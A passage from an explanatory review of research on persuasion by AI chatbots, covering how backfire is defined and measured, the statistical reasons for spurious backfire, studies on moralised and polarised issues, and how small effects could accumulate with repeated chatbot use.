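New messages in favour of a conspiracy theory should also narrow the gap between the groups, because the control group already believes the theory and its belief has less room to rise. The gap barely narrowed in two months. Either the people whom the AI had persuaded saw few such messages, in which case the effect lasted because of their surroundings, or they saw the messages but were no longer convinced, in which case it lasted because of the changed belief itself.

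## What counts as backfire, and how often it is found

In the experiments described so far, conversations with AI usually moved average opinion towards the position the AI argued for, even if most of the effect later faded. Persuasion backfires when it pushes people away from that position. The best-known evidence for backfire comes from a 2010 study of news articles, but later researchers have mostly failed to find it again. Some recent papers report that persuasion backfired on more than a third of people, but these figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted as backfire.

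### Backfire, resistance and polarisation

Researchers calculate backfire the same way as persuasion, by comparing people who had the conversation with a control group. If support for a tax averages 46 out of 100 after a conversation in favour of it and 50 in the control group, the conversation has backfired by 4 points. A fall in support that both groups share is drift and doesn't count as backfire. A conversation can also backfire when support rises, for example by 1 point among people who heard the arguments and 5 points in the control group.

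Resistance means the message has little or no effect. To show it, a study needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any sizeable effect. An interval from −1 to 1 point does this, while one from −8 to 8 is compatible with persuasion, resistance and backfire. Papers sometimes confuse resistance with backfire. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counted 32 of 62 liberals as backfire cases after a chatbot argued for more defence spending, but those 32 appear to have kept their original answer. Only 11 percent of the 62 lowered their answer, compared with 13 percent of liberals who talked with a neutral chatbot.

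Disliking the messenger is also distinct from backfire, since a person can find a chatbot biased, argue with it throughout, and still end up closer to its position. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who had read the strongest warning about ChatGPT's bias argued with it more, but their agreement with the misconception still fell. Angry replies and low trust ratings are therefore weak evidence of which way an opinion moved.

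Polarisation means that the gap between two groups widens, which can happen without any backfire. If a conversation raises support for a tax by 8 points among its supporters and 2 points among its opponents, the gap grows by 6 points although both groups moved towards the chatbot's position. Groups can also move apart after reading balanced material. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one favouring each side. Both groups reported that their views had become more extreme. This does not meet the definition of backfire used here, because the material argued for both positions and so had no single opposite direction. The evidence for polarisation was also limited, because the experiment had no control group and relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed.

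### Averages, subgroups and individuals

Average backfire is the easiest kind to test. Researchers compare everyone in the persuasion group with everyone in the control group, and conclude that the message backfired if the whole confidence interval for the difference between them lies below zero.

To test for subgroup backfire, researchers make the same comparison within a group such as conservatives or strong opponents of the policy. They should define the group by answers given before the conversation, because the conversation could change later answers. Backfire requires an effect below zero within the subgroup. A difference from other participants isn't enough, since effects of 8 and 2 points differ but are both positive. Subgroup estimates are also less precise. In a subgroup with a quarter of the participants, the standard error is about twice as large as in the full sample.

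Individual backfire is much harder to establish. To know whether a conversation made one woman less supportive of a tax, a researcher would need both her answer after that conversation and the answer she would have given if she had chatted about holidays instead, but the researcher can observe only one of them.

A randomised experiment can still show the minimum share of people a message repelled. Suppose 20 percent of the persuasion group finish with a rating below 30, compared with 12 percent of the control group. Apart from chance, the two groups would have had the same ratings without the persuasion, so at least 8 percent of people finished below 30 because of the conversation. The share repelled may be higher, because the persuasion may also have raised some people's ratings above 30 and lowered others' without taking them below it. The calculation doesn't identify who was repelled.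 To learn about individuals, researchers could have each person discuss many issues, some with a persuasive chatbot and some with a neutral one, and estimate that person's average response.

### The search for backfire from 2010 to 2021

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) tested corrections in mock news articles on students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. In the first experiment, in autumn 2005, 130 students read an article in which President Bush defended the Iraq war by warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For some students, chosen at random, the article also reported the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the United States invaded. All the students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

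Among the 33 conservatives, 32 percent of those who did not get the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64 percent of those who did. Among everyone else, the figures were 22 percent and 13 percent. Nyhan and Reifler compared randomly assigned groups, so this counts as subgroup backfire under the definition above, but 33 people is a very small sample. If about half of the conservatives were in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 32-point difference runs from about 0 to 64 points.

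Nyhan and Reifler tested the Iraq correction again in spring 2006, as part of a second study with 197 students. This time they used a shorter correction and a simpler statement, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. They suggested that the result may have changed because the Bush administration had begun to justify the war in other ways, because conservatives cared less about Iraq by then, or because the simpler statement left less room for interpretation. The original wording seems a likely cause of the earlier result, since a reader could accept that the Americans had found no weapons and conclude that Saddam must have hidden or destroyed them, as the original statement claimed.

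The second study also produced a new case of backfire. Bush had said that his tax cuts helped increase government revenue, and the correction explained that revenue had fallen for three years after the first cuts. Among 60 conservatives, 36 percent of those who did not see the correction agreed that the cuts had increased revenue, compared with 67 percent of those who saw it. A correction of the false claim that Bush had banned stem cell research persuaded centrists and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals, the group Nyhan and Reifler expected to hold that misconception. An experiment reported only in a footnote, on a claim by the film-maker Michael Moore about the war in Afghanistan, found no significant effect. Two of the five experiments showed backfire, and one of those two results reversed when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment with different wording.

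Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale, in five experiments covering more than 10,100 people and 52 issues on which they thought backfire was plausible. They compared people who read a misleading claim and a correction with people who read only the claim. None of the corrections backfired. In a 2016 interview with Poynter, a journalism institute, they said that people across the political spectrum had moved at least part of the way towards the facts, though people were especially willing to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

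Wood and Porter studied factual beliefs, whereas most AI persuasion experiments measure attitudes. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018; journal version 2020) is closer to those experiments. It reports three survey experiments that gave people information or arguments about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Two used workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and one used a nationally representative sample. Guess and Coppock found no evidence of backlash, their word for backfire, even in conditions where theory made it likely. The online appendix reports separate results for people with extreme attitudes, people who considered the issue important, and supporters of different parties. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* later listed eight corrections, including a misprinted table and three wrong participant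 counts, but the effects in all three experiments were still in the direction of the information.

In *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020), Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed the evidence, concluded that backfire was not a robust finding, and called for more reliable measures and more powerful designs. Without a control group, an unreliable measure can produce apparent backfire among people who already reject a false claim, because unusually low belief ratings tend to rise when people are asked again. Even with a control group, an unreliable measure makes the comparison less precise, so a small study is more likely to find a reversal by chance.

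In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan argued that researchers and journalists had exaggerated his earlier finding. He wrote that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, and that false beliefs survive mainly because the improvement often fades or messages from politicians and the media outweigh it.

The 2010 experiments still support the more modest claim that the same correction can affect conservatives and liberals differently, and may not change the views of those most inclined to a misconception. The tax-cut result is still evidence of backfire from a randomised experiment, but it comes from 60 conservative students who read one text and answered one question immediately afterwards. That is too little evidence to suggest that opposing arguments generally strengthen people's existing views, especially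 since much larger studies looked for backfire and found none.

### Why counting people who moved the wrong way misleads

Many papers report a backfire rate, meaning the share of people whose answer moved away from the position a message argued for. This share can be large even when the message repels nobody. Suppose a conversation moves every person exactly 3 points towards a tax. Their observed changes average 3 points but have a standard deviation of 10, entirely because of measurement error. If the changes follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the share below zero is:

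share that appears to move backwards = Φ(−3 ÷ 10) = Φ(−0.3) ≈ 0.38

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The conversation seems to have backfired for about 38 percent of people, although it persuaded everyone. In a control group with the same measurement error and no average change, half would appear to move backwards, so the conversation made apparent backward moves less common.

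The rate also depends on the quality of the survey question. If the same 3-point effect came with a standard deviation of 5 points, 27 percent would appear to move backwards, and with a standard deviation of 20 points, 44 percent would.

A weak message can have a low backfire rate simply because it leaves many answers unchanged. If 60 percent of readers keep their answer, 20 percent move towards the message and 20 percent move away, the backfire rate is 20 percent and the net gain is zero. A more persuasive message might move 70 percent of readers towards it and 30 percent away. Its backfire rate is higher, at 30 percent, but it has a net gain of 40 percentage points.

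Subtracting the control group's rate gives a minimum for the share of people the message moved down. If 45 percent of the persuasion group and 30 percent of the control group move down, the message moved at least 15 percent of people down, apart from chance. If the two rates are equal, the message may have moved no one down, or it may have moved some people down and kept an equal number from moving down.

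### The 39.3 percent backfire rate

In *When Truth Misleads*, Müller and Holzinger (2026) report a backfire rate of 39.3 percent for conventional fact-checking and 13.6 percent for a format they designed. They interpret the results as evidence that telling people the truth can strengthen false beliefs. The experiment used written materials rather than conversations with an AI.

Forty-five Austrian university students rated how true three claims were, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after a short exercise. The fact-checking group read a summary of the scientific evidence. Students who used Müller and Holzinger's format read how three groups might view the claim, such as physicists, medical researchers and critics of official medicine, then answered questions about where those views agreed and conflicted. The control group wrote their own arguments for and against the claim.

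In the control group, 25.9 percent of answers moved away from what Müller and Holzinger scored as the truth. The rate was about 13 percentage points higher with fact-checking. If every answer is treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 30 points. The uncertainty is probably greater, because each student rated several claims. The average change in belief did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .44). The highest backfire rate in any subgroup was 66.7 percent, among control participants with little trust in institutions. These participants had read no correction, and only five students in the whole experiment were in the low-trust category.

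The difference between the two formats is larger, about 26 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 9 to 42 on the same generous assumption. Random assignment would normally make this good evidence that fact-checking moved more answers away from the truth than the other format did, but Müller and Holzinger seem to have scored the direction of movement wrongly for at least one claim.

The study treated the vaccine claim as true, so it counted a lower rating after the exercise as backfire. But its supplement gives the wording students saw as "Vaccines alter the human genetic material", a false claim that the fact-check corrected. If the supplement is right, the study counted students who accepted the correction as cases of backfire.

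The scoring has a similar problem with the claim that trees in cities significantly reduce local air pollution. Müller and Holzinger scored it as true, but the fact-check explained that the effect is limited and that trees can even worsen pollution in narrow streets. A student who believed the fact-check might reasonably lower her rating of the claim, and the analysis would count that as backfire too.

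The table uses the published averages for each claim to show what happens if the vaccine scores change sign. It leaves the tree claim as published. Positive numbers mean movement towards the truth, in points on the 0 to 10 scale.

| Group | Answers | Published backfire rate | Published average change | Average change with the vaccine claim scored as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 56 | 39.3% | −0.39 | +0.57 |
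| Müller and Holzinger's format | 44 | 13.6% | 0.00 | +0.09 |
| Control | 58 | 25.9% | −0.14 | 0.00 |

This change moves fact-checking from the worst result to the best. The scoring could also explain a finding that Müller and Holzinger call surprising, that fact-checking did the most harm among students who trusted institutions most. Those students may have been the most willing to believe the fact-check. The remaining claim, that 5G mobile networks seriously damage health, is plainly false and doesn't have this scoring problem. On that claim, fact-checking moved students 1.00 point towards the truth, compared with 0.32 in the control group.

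The number of answers is also puzzling. Forty-five students rating three claims should give at most 135 answers, but the analysis contains 158.

If researchers resolved these problems, the randomised comparison could show whether one format lowered or raised ratings more than another. It still could not show that fact-checking had moved 39.3 percent of students away from the truth, or which students it had affected.

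### False reversals in subgroups

Comparing people with a control group avoids the problem with individual backfire rates, but researchers who repeat the comparison in many subgroups can still find false reversals. Suppose an experiment has 2,000 participants, half of them in the control group, and a persuasive conversation moves everyone in the other half by 3 points. Individual changes again have a standard deviation of 10 points. The researchers then divide the sample into 20 subgroups of 100 people, such as young urban women or older rural men, with half of each subgroup in the control group.

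The standard error in each subgroup is 2 points, so each has about a 7 percent chance of showing a negative effect, and there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will. A chart of the results would then seem to show that the conversation backfired in at least one group, even though it persuaded every group equally.

Few of these false reversals would be statistically significant, because the true effect is well above zero. The risk is greater where persuasion does nothing at all, which is also where researchers are most likely to look for backfire. With no true effect, each subgroup has a 2.5 percent chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. The chance of at least one among 20 independent subgroups is:

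1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

With a standard error of 2 points, an apparent backfire would have to be about 4 points or more to be statistically significant, so any significant result would look large.

Wood and Porter tested 52 corrections and found no significant reversals. By the same calculation, we would expect about one by chance if none of the corrections had any effect, so finding none fits better with corrections that mostly worked.

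Researchers may also choose a subgroup after seeing the results. When the second Iraq correction worked on conservatives as a whole, Nyhan and Reifler looked at the 34 students who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. Only eight of them were conservatives. The correction did not seem to help these most committed conservatives. Its estimated effect was in the wrong direction, but narrowly missed significance even at the lenient 10 percent level. Nyhan and Reifler describe the analysis as post hoc and say it pushes the data to the limit. With perhaps four conservatives in each group, one unusual answer could change the result considerably.

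Preregistration makes this kind of selection harder to hide, because researchers specify the subgroups, outcome and statistical test in advance. They can still explore other subgroups later, but readers can tell which results the researchers predicted. Preregistration cannot make up for a small sample or incorrect scoring. Müller and Holzinger say they preregistered the prediction that neither format would produce a significant average improvement. With 45 students, that prediction had a good chance of coming true even if one format worked modestly well.

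A preregistered plan with 20 subgroup tests still needs a correction for the number of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5 percent threshold by 20, so each subgroup result needs a p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive across the 20 tests at or below 5 percent. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

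Stricter thresholds also make real backfire harder to detect. In the example with 100 people per subgroup, a test would detect a true backfire of 4 points about half the time without correction, but only about 15 percent of the time with the Bonferroni correction. To raise that to 80 percent, researchers would need about 370 people in each subgroup, or roughly 7,500 in all. If they named a single subgroup in advance, such as the policy's strongest opponents, about 200 people from that subgroup would be enough.

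## Moralised and polarised issues

Conversations with AI have moved strong opponents on some divisive subjects, in one case by about 15 points, though they moved Americans much less on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Persuasion should be most likely to backfire on subjects such as abortion, guns and immigration, because many people think one side is morally wrong and many treat their own answer as part of who they are. Five studies report that a message moved people away from the position it argued for, but only two of those results are well supported by the study's design, and neither involved a conversation with an AI.

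### What moral conviction is

A person has a moral conviction about an issue when she feels that her attitude is based on right and wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure this with direct questions, such as how far a person's position reflects her core moral beliefs. Moral conviction is a property of a person's attitude rather than of the issue. One voter may support legal abortion because she believes a ban would be unjust, and another because she expects a ban to be expensive and ineffective.

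People can hold extreme or important attitudes without seeing the issue as a moral one. Someone might rate her support for a new runway at 2 out of 100 because planes would pass over her house, without thinking its supporters are doing anything wrong. Someone else might rate her support for the death penalty at 40 because she sees serious moral reasons on both sides. Moral conviction also differs from partisanship. Parties can divide sharply over a technical question such as the rate of corporation tax, while moral convictions about eating meat often cut across party lines.

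In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Bauman and Sargis found that people with stronger moral convictions wanted to keep more distance from those who disagreed with them, even after controlling for how extreme, important and certain their attitudes were. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka found that people with a strong moral conviction against torture were less likely to conform to a group that supported it. These results are correlational, since researchers cannot randomly assign moral convictions. People with strong convictions may also know more about the issue or have argued about it more often.

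### Why these attitudes might resist persuasion

Some people refuse to weigh a wrong against a benefit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock called the values behind such refusals sacred. Someone who believes execution is wrong in itself has no reason to change her mind when an AI tells her it deters murder, even if she accepts the evidence. This could be a particular obstacle for AI persuasion, because the most effective method researchers have found is supplying facts, and most facts about a policy concern its consequences.

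People who care about an issue may also argue back. They often have objections ready, and typing each one rehearses a reason for their own view. If they produce enough good objections, they could leave the conversation more opposed than before, whereas refusing a trade-off would only leave their opinion unchanged.

People may also resist changing their minds for social reasons. A gun owner who comes to favour a ban may have to explain herself to friends and family, which gives her a motive to reject the argument however good it is. That motive may be weaker with an AI, because its opinion of her has no consequences. Lira Luttges and colleagues had American partisans choose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with a member of the other party and a period spent reflecting on their own death. They adjusted the length of the reflection until each person found the two equally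 unappealing. The average length was 9.65 minutes when the partner was human and 5.06 minutes when an AI played the member of the other party.

Opinions on a famous controversy may also be hard to move because people have already heard the arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found some support for this. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 percentage points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures measure only the AI's lead over humans, not its total effect.

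### No room left on the scale

A rating can also fail to change because it is already at the end of the scale, which researchers call a ceiling effect. In the US election experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, at least half of the participants said at the start that they were 100 percent likely to vote. Among Harris supporters who started below 100, those who talked with the pro-Harris AI finished 5.2 points more likely to vote than those who talked with the pro-Trump AI. Among Harris supporters who started at 100, the difference was 0.5 points. Among Trump supporters, the corresponding differences in favour of the pro-Trump AI were 4.0 and 0.8 points. Participants who started at 100 may have become more determined to vote by as much as the others did, but they could not report an increase on this scale.

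Ratings at the ceiling can also produce false backfire. In the Canadian experiment, supporters of Mark Carney who had started at 100 were 1.2 points less likely to vote after talking with the pro-Carney AI (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 2.3). Their ratings could only stay at 100 or fall, so any measurement error lowered the average. The supplement gives this explanation for a similar fall in Poland.

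Opponents of a policy already score near the bottom of a support scale, so the scale can record a large move towards the message but only a small move away from it. This can hide backfire. Suppose opponents all start at 5 out of 100, and a conversation makes half of them 12 points more favourable and the other half 12 points more hostile. The first half rise to 17, but the second half can fall only to 0. The average therefore rises by 3.5 points, although the true average change is zero. Researchers could check for this by also asking whether people would sign a petition or give money to stop the policy.

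### Opponents who changed their minds

People who oppose a policy do change their views when their starting position leaves room for it. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 48 percent of people who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. A small change, such as from 45 to 55, may be enough to cross the midpoint, and some people would cross it through measurement error alone. But those errors should be equally common with AI and human partners, so they do not explain the AI's advantage of 16.5 percentage points (12.9 to 20.1) in the share converted.

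The AI beat the human persuaders on all ten policy questions, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points on the agreement scale. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed relatively little with the policy (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those who agreed relatively strongly (the 75th). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that the second group had less room to move. These results are limited evidence about the hardest subjects, because the debaters had picked the policies they expected to argue most persuasively. A small lead on one question could also mean that the humans argued it well, rather than that opinion was hard to shift.

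Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested extreme attitudes more directly, using a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. In a preregistered analysis, 99 strong opponents either talked with an AI that argued for the measure or were in a control group. The AI raised support by 14.8 points relative to the control group (6.0 to 23.7). The opponents' average support probably remained well below 50, so most of them would still have voted no. Their views on legalising cannabis hardly changed (−1.3 points, −7.1 to 4.5), which suggests that they responded to the arguments about psychedelics rather than becoming more liberal about drugs in general. Among 209 strong supporters, an AI that argued against the measure lowered support by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9).

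Extreme attitudes can therefore change a lot in one conversation, at least on a subject that most voters had probably heard little about. People usually know far more about presidential candidates.

### Why Trump and Harris were harder

In the US experiment, people who talked with the pro-Trump AI ended 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked with the pro-Harris AI (2.0 to 3.7). The equivalent difference was 10.0 points in Canada, where the AIs supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 in Poland, where they supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The two AIs in each country moved people in opposite directions, so the average person moved about half that difference.

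Lin, Czarnek and colleagues suggest that American opinions were already more fixed, and their data partly support this. The regression predicting people's second rating from their first explains 94 percent of the variation in the US, compared with 79 to 80 percent in Canada and Poland. This is partly because American ratings were more spread out. But the unexplained variation was also smaller in the US, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with about 17 in Canada and Poland (estimated from the published coefficients).

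Lack of room on the rating scale probably doesn't fully explain why Americans moved less than Canadians and Poles. American ratings lay closer to the two ends, and someone who already rates Harris as highly as possible cannot move further towards her. But people who talked with an AI arguing for the candidate they opposed had most of the scale available. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump. Canadians and Poles moved about 5 points on average, even though that average includes people who already agreed with the AI.

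The choice of subject does not explain the small effect either. Half of the American conversations were about the candidates' policies and half about their personal qualities, and even the more persuasive half produced a gap of only about 3.8 points.

"Fixed" could mean that people are loyal to a party or that they already know the candidates. Polish politics is also sharply divided, yet the AI there moved people more than three times as far as in the US, which suggests that party loyalty isn't the full explanation. Trump had been a nominee for president three times, while Carney had entered electoral politics only that year and Nawrocki was much less familiar to voters before he ran. New information also seems to have mattered a great deal in Canada and Poland. When the researchers told the AI not to use facts, the gap shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. An AI can give voters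 more new information about an unfamiliar candidate, which may be why the AI in the US was more persuasive when it argued for Harris than for Trump.

Some evidence also supports the loyalty explanation. The American conversations left feelings towards both parties unchanged, while the Canadian ones made people warmer towards the party whose leader the AI favoured, by 2.2 points for the Liberals and 3.9 for the Conservatives. The data cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because people were not randomly assigned to countries and the experiments also differed in timing and AI models.

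### The reported reversals

The defence-spending study by Wise and colleagues had a control group but was small, and the researchers call it exploratory. One chatbot argued for cutting the US defence budget, one argued for raising it, and one stayed neutral. The researchers report that a third of conservatives reacted against the chatbot that argued for cuts. They list 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked with that chatbot as favouring an increase, but also 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to 30 percentage points.

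Slightly more conservatives also favoured cuts after talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts than after talking to the neutral one (8 compared with 6). Supporters of an increase therefore outnumbered supporters of cuts by 4 after the persuasive chatbot (12 to 8) and by 3 after the neutral one (9 to 6). Eight of the 12 apparent backfire cases may not be backfire, because according to the paper these people chose a lower spending rating and wanted more money for things such as health care or infrastructure.

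Dropout is another problem. Wise and colleagues recruited 514 people and analysed 336, leaving out anyone who exchanged fewer than six messages with the chatbot. People annoyed by the chatbot may well have stopped early. Wise and colleagues interpret the result as a reaction to opposed values, but they instructed both persuasive chatbots to draw on fiscal conservatism. The two chatbots differed in the policy they argued for, so the study cannot show what happens when a chatbot appeals to values that a person rejects. Some opponents also seem to have been persuaded. The paper lists 37 percent of liberals as favouring an increase after talking with the chatbot that argued for one, compared with 13 percent after talking with the neutral one.

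Lin, Czarnek and colleagues report a reversal in Poland. When the pro-Nawrocki AI could not use facts, his own supporters moved 3.29 points towards Trzaskowski (0.90 to 5.69). The supplement says that the AI caused this shift, and places the result among its preregistered secondary analyses. But the figure is a change from before the conversation to after it, with no neutral group to subtract. Nawrocki's supporters had high first ratings, and high ratings tend to fall when people answer again:

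expected fall from error alone = (1 − reliability) × (supporters' average − overall average)

If supporters averaged 80, all participants averaged 40 and the reliability was 0.92, measurement error alone would be expected to lower the supporters' average by 3.2 points. Preference for Nawrocki rose by 0.4 points across all participants after the same conversations, so people who did not support him must have moved towards him. Measurement error produces this kind of movement towards the middle from both ends.

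The experiment's main regression also allows a comparison between randomly assigned groups. It implies that, when the AIs argued without facts, Nawrocki supporters who talked with the pro-Nawrocki AI finished about 2 points closer to him than those who talked with the pro-Trzaskowski AI. The published data therefore give little reason to believe in backfire, though they don't rule it out, because both AIs could have pushed his supporters away.

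Evidence from social media is more mixed. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues paid randomly selected Democrats and Republicans to follow a Twitter account that reposted messages from politicians, media organisations and campaigners on the other side for a month. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative than the Republican control group. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant. The study was preregistered and randomised, with about 1,650 participants, so the result for Republicans is fairly good evidence of backfire in a subgroup. The cause is less clear, because messages from opposing politicians contain insults and party slogans as well as arguments.

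Yang, Qureshi and Zaman (2020), in *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*, ran a Twitter experiment with 1,336 users who had posted hostile messages about immigration. One automated account posted arguments for immigration every day, another began by agreeing with the users and gradually shifted to supporting immigration, and a control account posted nothing. The two active accounts also liked the posts of a random half of their followers. The researchers counted how often users wrote "illegals", a hostile word for immigrants. People who received both arguments and likes used the word more often than the control group did.

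This is weaker evidence than the result from Bail and colleagues. Only one account used each method, so a difference between methods could be a difference between accounts. Users wrote "illegals" in only about one to four tweets per thousand, and the statistical model appears to treat tweets by the same person as independent, so a few prolific users could have produced the result. People may also use the word more often because they are discussing immigration more, without having become more hostile. Yang and colleagues mention no preregistration when they describe the design. In the last month, when the accounts had gone silent, followers of the arguing account who had received likes no longer differed significantly from those who had not.

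The best evidence for backfire comes from survey messages about trade. In *Disagreement Spillovers*, Bonomi (2026) conducted preregistered experiments with a total of about 6,500 American adults. In the main experiment, some people read an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement. For others, the same speaker also took a position on abortion, and a control group read nothing. When the speaker argued for the agreement but disagreed with readers about abortion, support for the agreement was 10.9 percentage points lower than in the control group (about 4.5 to 17.3).

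The argument against the agreement did not backfire. A disagreeable position on abortion weakened its effect by 20 percentage points, but support for the agreement still fell to 27.5 points below the control group's level. The two messages probably had different outcomes because the argument against had a much larger effect to begin with. The published figures imply that the argument for the agreement raised support by only about 2 points when it appeared alone, while the argument against lowered it by about 48. A 13-point loss was therefore enough to turn the first effect into a drop of about 11 points, while more than half of the second remained after a 20-point loss.

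Bonomi also tested why this happens. The penalty disappeared when different speakers made the two statements, so thinking about abortion was not enough to cause it. It remained when the speaker was described as non-partisan, and among independents. Agreeing with the speaker about abortion brought no clear gain. Bonomi infers from this that people distance themselves from a speaker whose morals they reject, because agreement should have helped if they were only judging how far to trust the speaker. The result suggests that a chatbot's argument about trade could backfire if it first gives an opinion on abortion that the user rejects. It does not show that arguments about abortion backfire, because the study measured the effect on trade, which few people moralise.

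### Moral reframing

A persuader who expects moral resistance can appeal to the audience's own values, a technique called moral reframing. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives supported universal health care more after reading an argument about purity, which warned of disease among the uninsured, than after one about fairness. Liberals supported military spending more when the argument presented the armed forces as a way out of disadvantage than when it appealed to loyalty and authority.

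Strong moral conviction may make people more open to a moral argument than to a practical one. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019), Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty measured how far people's attitudes rested on moral concerns, then showed them either a moral or a practical argument for the other side. People whose attitudes rested more on moral concerns were persuaded more by the moral argument than the practical one, and the reverse was true for the rest. An AI that gives only practical arguments could therefore fail to persuade someone when a moral one would have worked.

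So far, moral reframing has not helped AI persuaders. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested several strategies and found that moral reframing was less persuasive than simply instructing the model to persuade. Supplying information worked best. These results are averages across a very wide range of British policy issues, and most people probably have no strong moral conviction about many of them. The results are therefore compatible with the 2019 experiments, in which practical arguments did better on attitudes with little moral basis. To find out whether reframing helps where conviction is strong, researchers would have to measure conviction before the conversation and then randomly assign the type of argument.

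Changing sides gradually, as one of the Twitter accounts did, is a related way to establish common ground. Combined with likes, it was the most effective method Yang and colleagues tried. But it requires the persuader to post arguments it does not intend to support, in this case attacks on immigration.

### Moral issues and follow-up surveys

No published experiment seems to have had an AI argue about abortion, guns, immigration or transgender rights, measured each person's moral conviction, and surveyed the same people again weeks later. Few have done even two of these. Lasting change on such subjects is possible when humans do the persuading. Canvassers have produced small changes in attitudes towards immigrants and transgender people that lasted for months.

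In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) reports two preregistered experiments that used GPT-4o to try to move Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale. In the first, on US support for Ukraine, the chatbot reduced polarisation, or how far people stood from the middle option, by about 20 percentage points relative to a control chatbot. The effect was still significant 29 days later, when 70 percent of the participants answered what looked like an unrelated survey. However, Walter had instructed the control chatbot to make people feel more confident in their existing opinion. If this worked, part of the difference comes from the control group becoming firmer in its views.

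Walter's second experiment was about immigration. Conversations with the AI, conversations with paid human persuaders and a written list of arguments each reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. Unlike the first experiment, this one had no neutral control group, and it excluded everyone who had started at the middle option. Measurement error alone would therefore bring some people closer to the middle, so the AI's own effect could be well below 10 points. Walter also asked participants whether they shared moral values with people who held opposing opinions, and only the AI conversation increased agreement. But this question measures how people see their opponents' morals, not how moral they consider their own attitude to be.

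In a study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, 67 percent of people who had discussed immigration with a chatbot playing a typical opponent then chose a real conversation with someone from the other party over three minutes of reflecting on their own death, compared with 61 percent of the control group. This result did not require changing anyone's view of immigration, and the researchers measured it only on the same day.

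One week after conversations about the environment, Democrats still felt warmer towards Republicans, and the remaining gain was about twice as large in the more extreme half (0.26 standard deviations, 0.11 to 0.40) as in the whole group. This suggests that strong partisanship does not always prevent lasting change, but the finding is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the preregistered test of whether the effect grew with extremity was not significant (p = .11). Many participants also rated Republicans at or near 0, and if the most extreme Democrats were the most likely to do so, they had the most room to become warmer.

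## Repeated exposure in ordinary chatbot use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to have conversations about a subject the researchers chose. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for recipes, emails and homework could encounter the same political slant many times, in answers to questions she asked for other reasons. Each answer might change her opinion very little, and whether these small changes add up to a large one depends on how much of each fades before the next.

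### When small effects add up

Suppose each exposure adds a fixed amount a to the effect, and a fixed share d of the total disappears before the next exposure. Just after the nth exposure, the effect is:

effect = a × [1 − (1 − d)ⁿ] ÷ d

The effect accumulates at first, growing with almost every exposure. But a larger effect also loses more between exposures, and eventually the loss equals the amount each exposure adds. The effect then saturates, leveling off at a ÷ d, where a is the amount each exposure adds and d is the fraction lost between exposures.

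The level depends heavily on how often the exposures come. If 40 percent of an effect remains after a month, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, and it fades at a steady rate, an exposure that adds 1 pp leads to these long-run effects:

| Exposure | Share lost before the next one | Effect levels off at |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 60% | about 1.7 pp |
| Weekly | 19% | about 5 pp |
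| Daily | 3% | about 33 pp |

The last row is unrealistic because the hundredth repetition of an argument surely adds less than the first. People run out of new reasons to hear, and those who have already moved have less room to move further. If opinion on an issue can shift by at most 20 pp, and each exposure covers 5 percent of the remaining distance, the first exposure still adds 1 pp, but the shift from daily exposure now levels off at about 13 pp.

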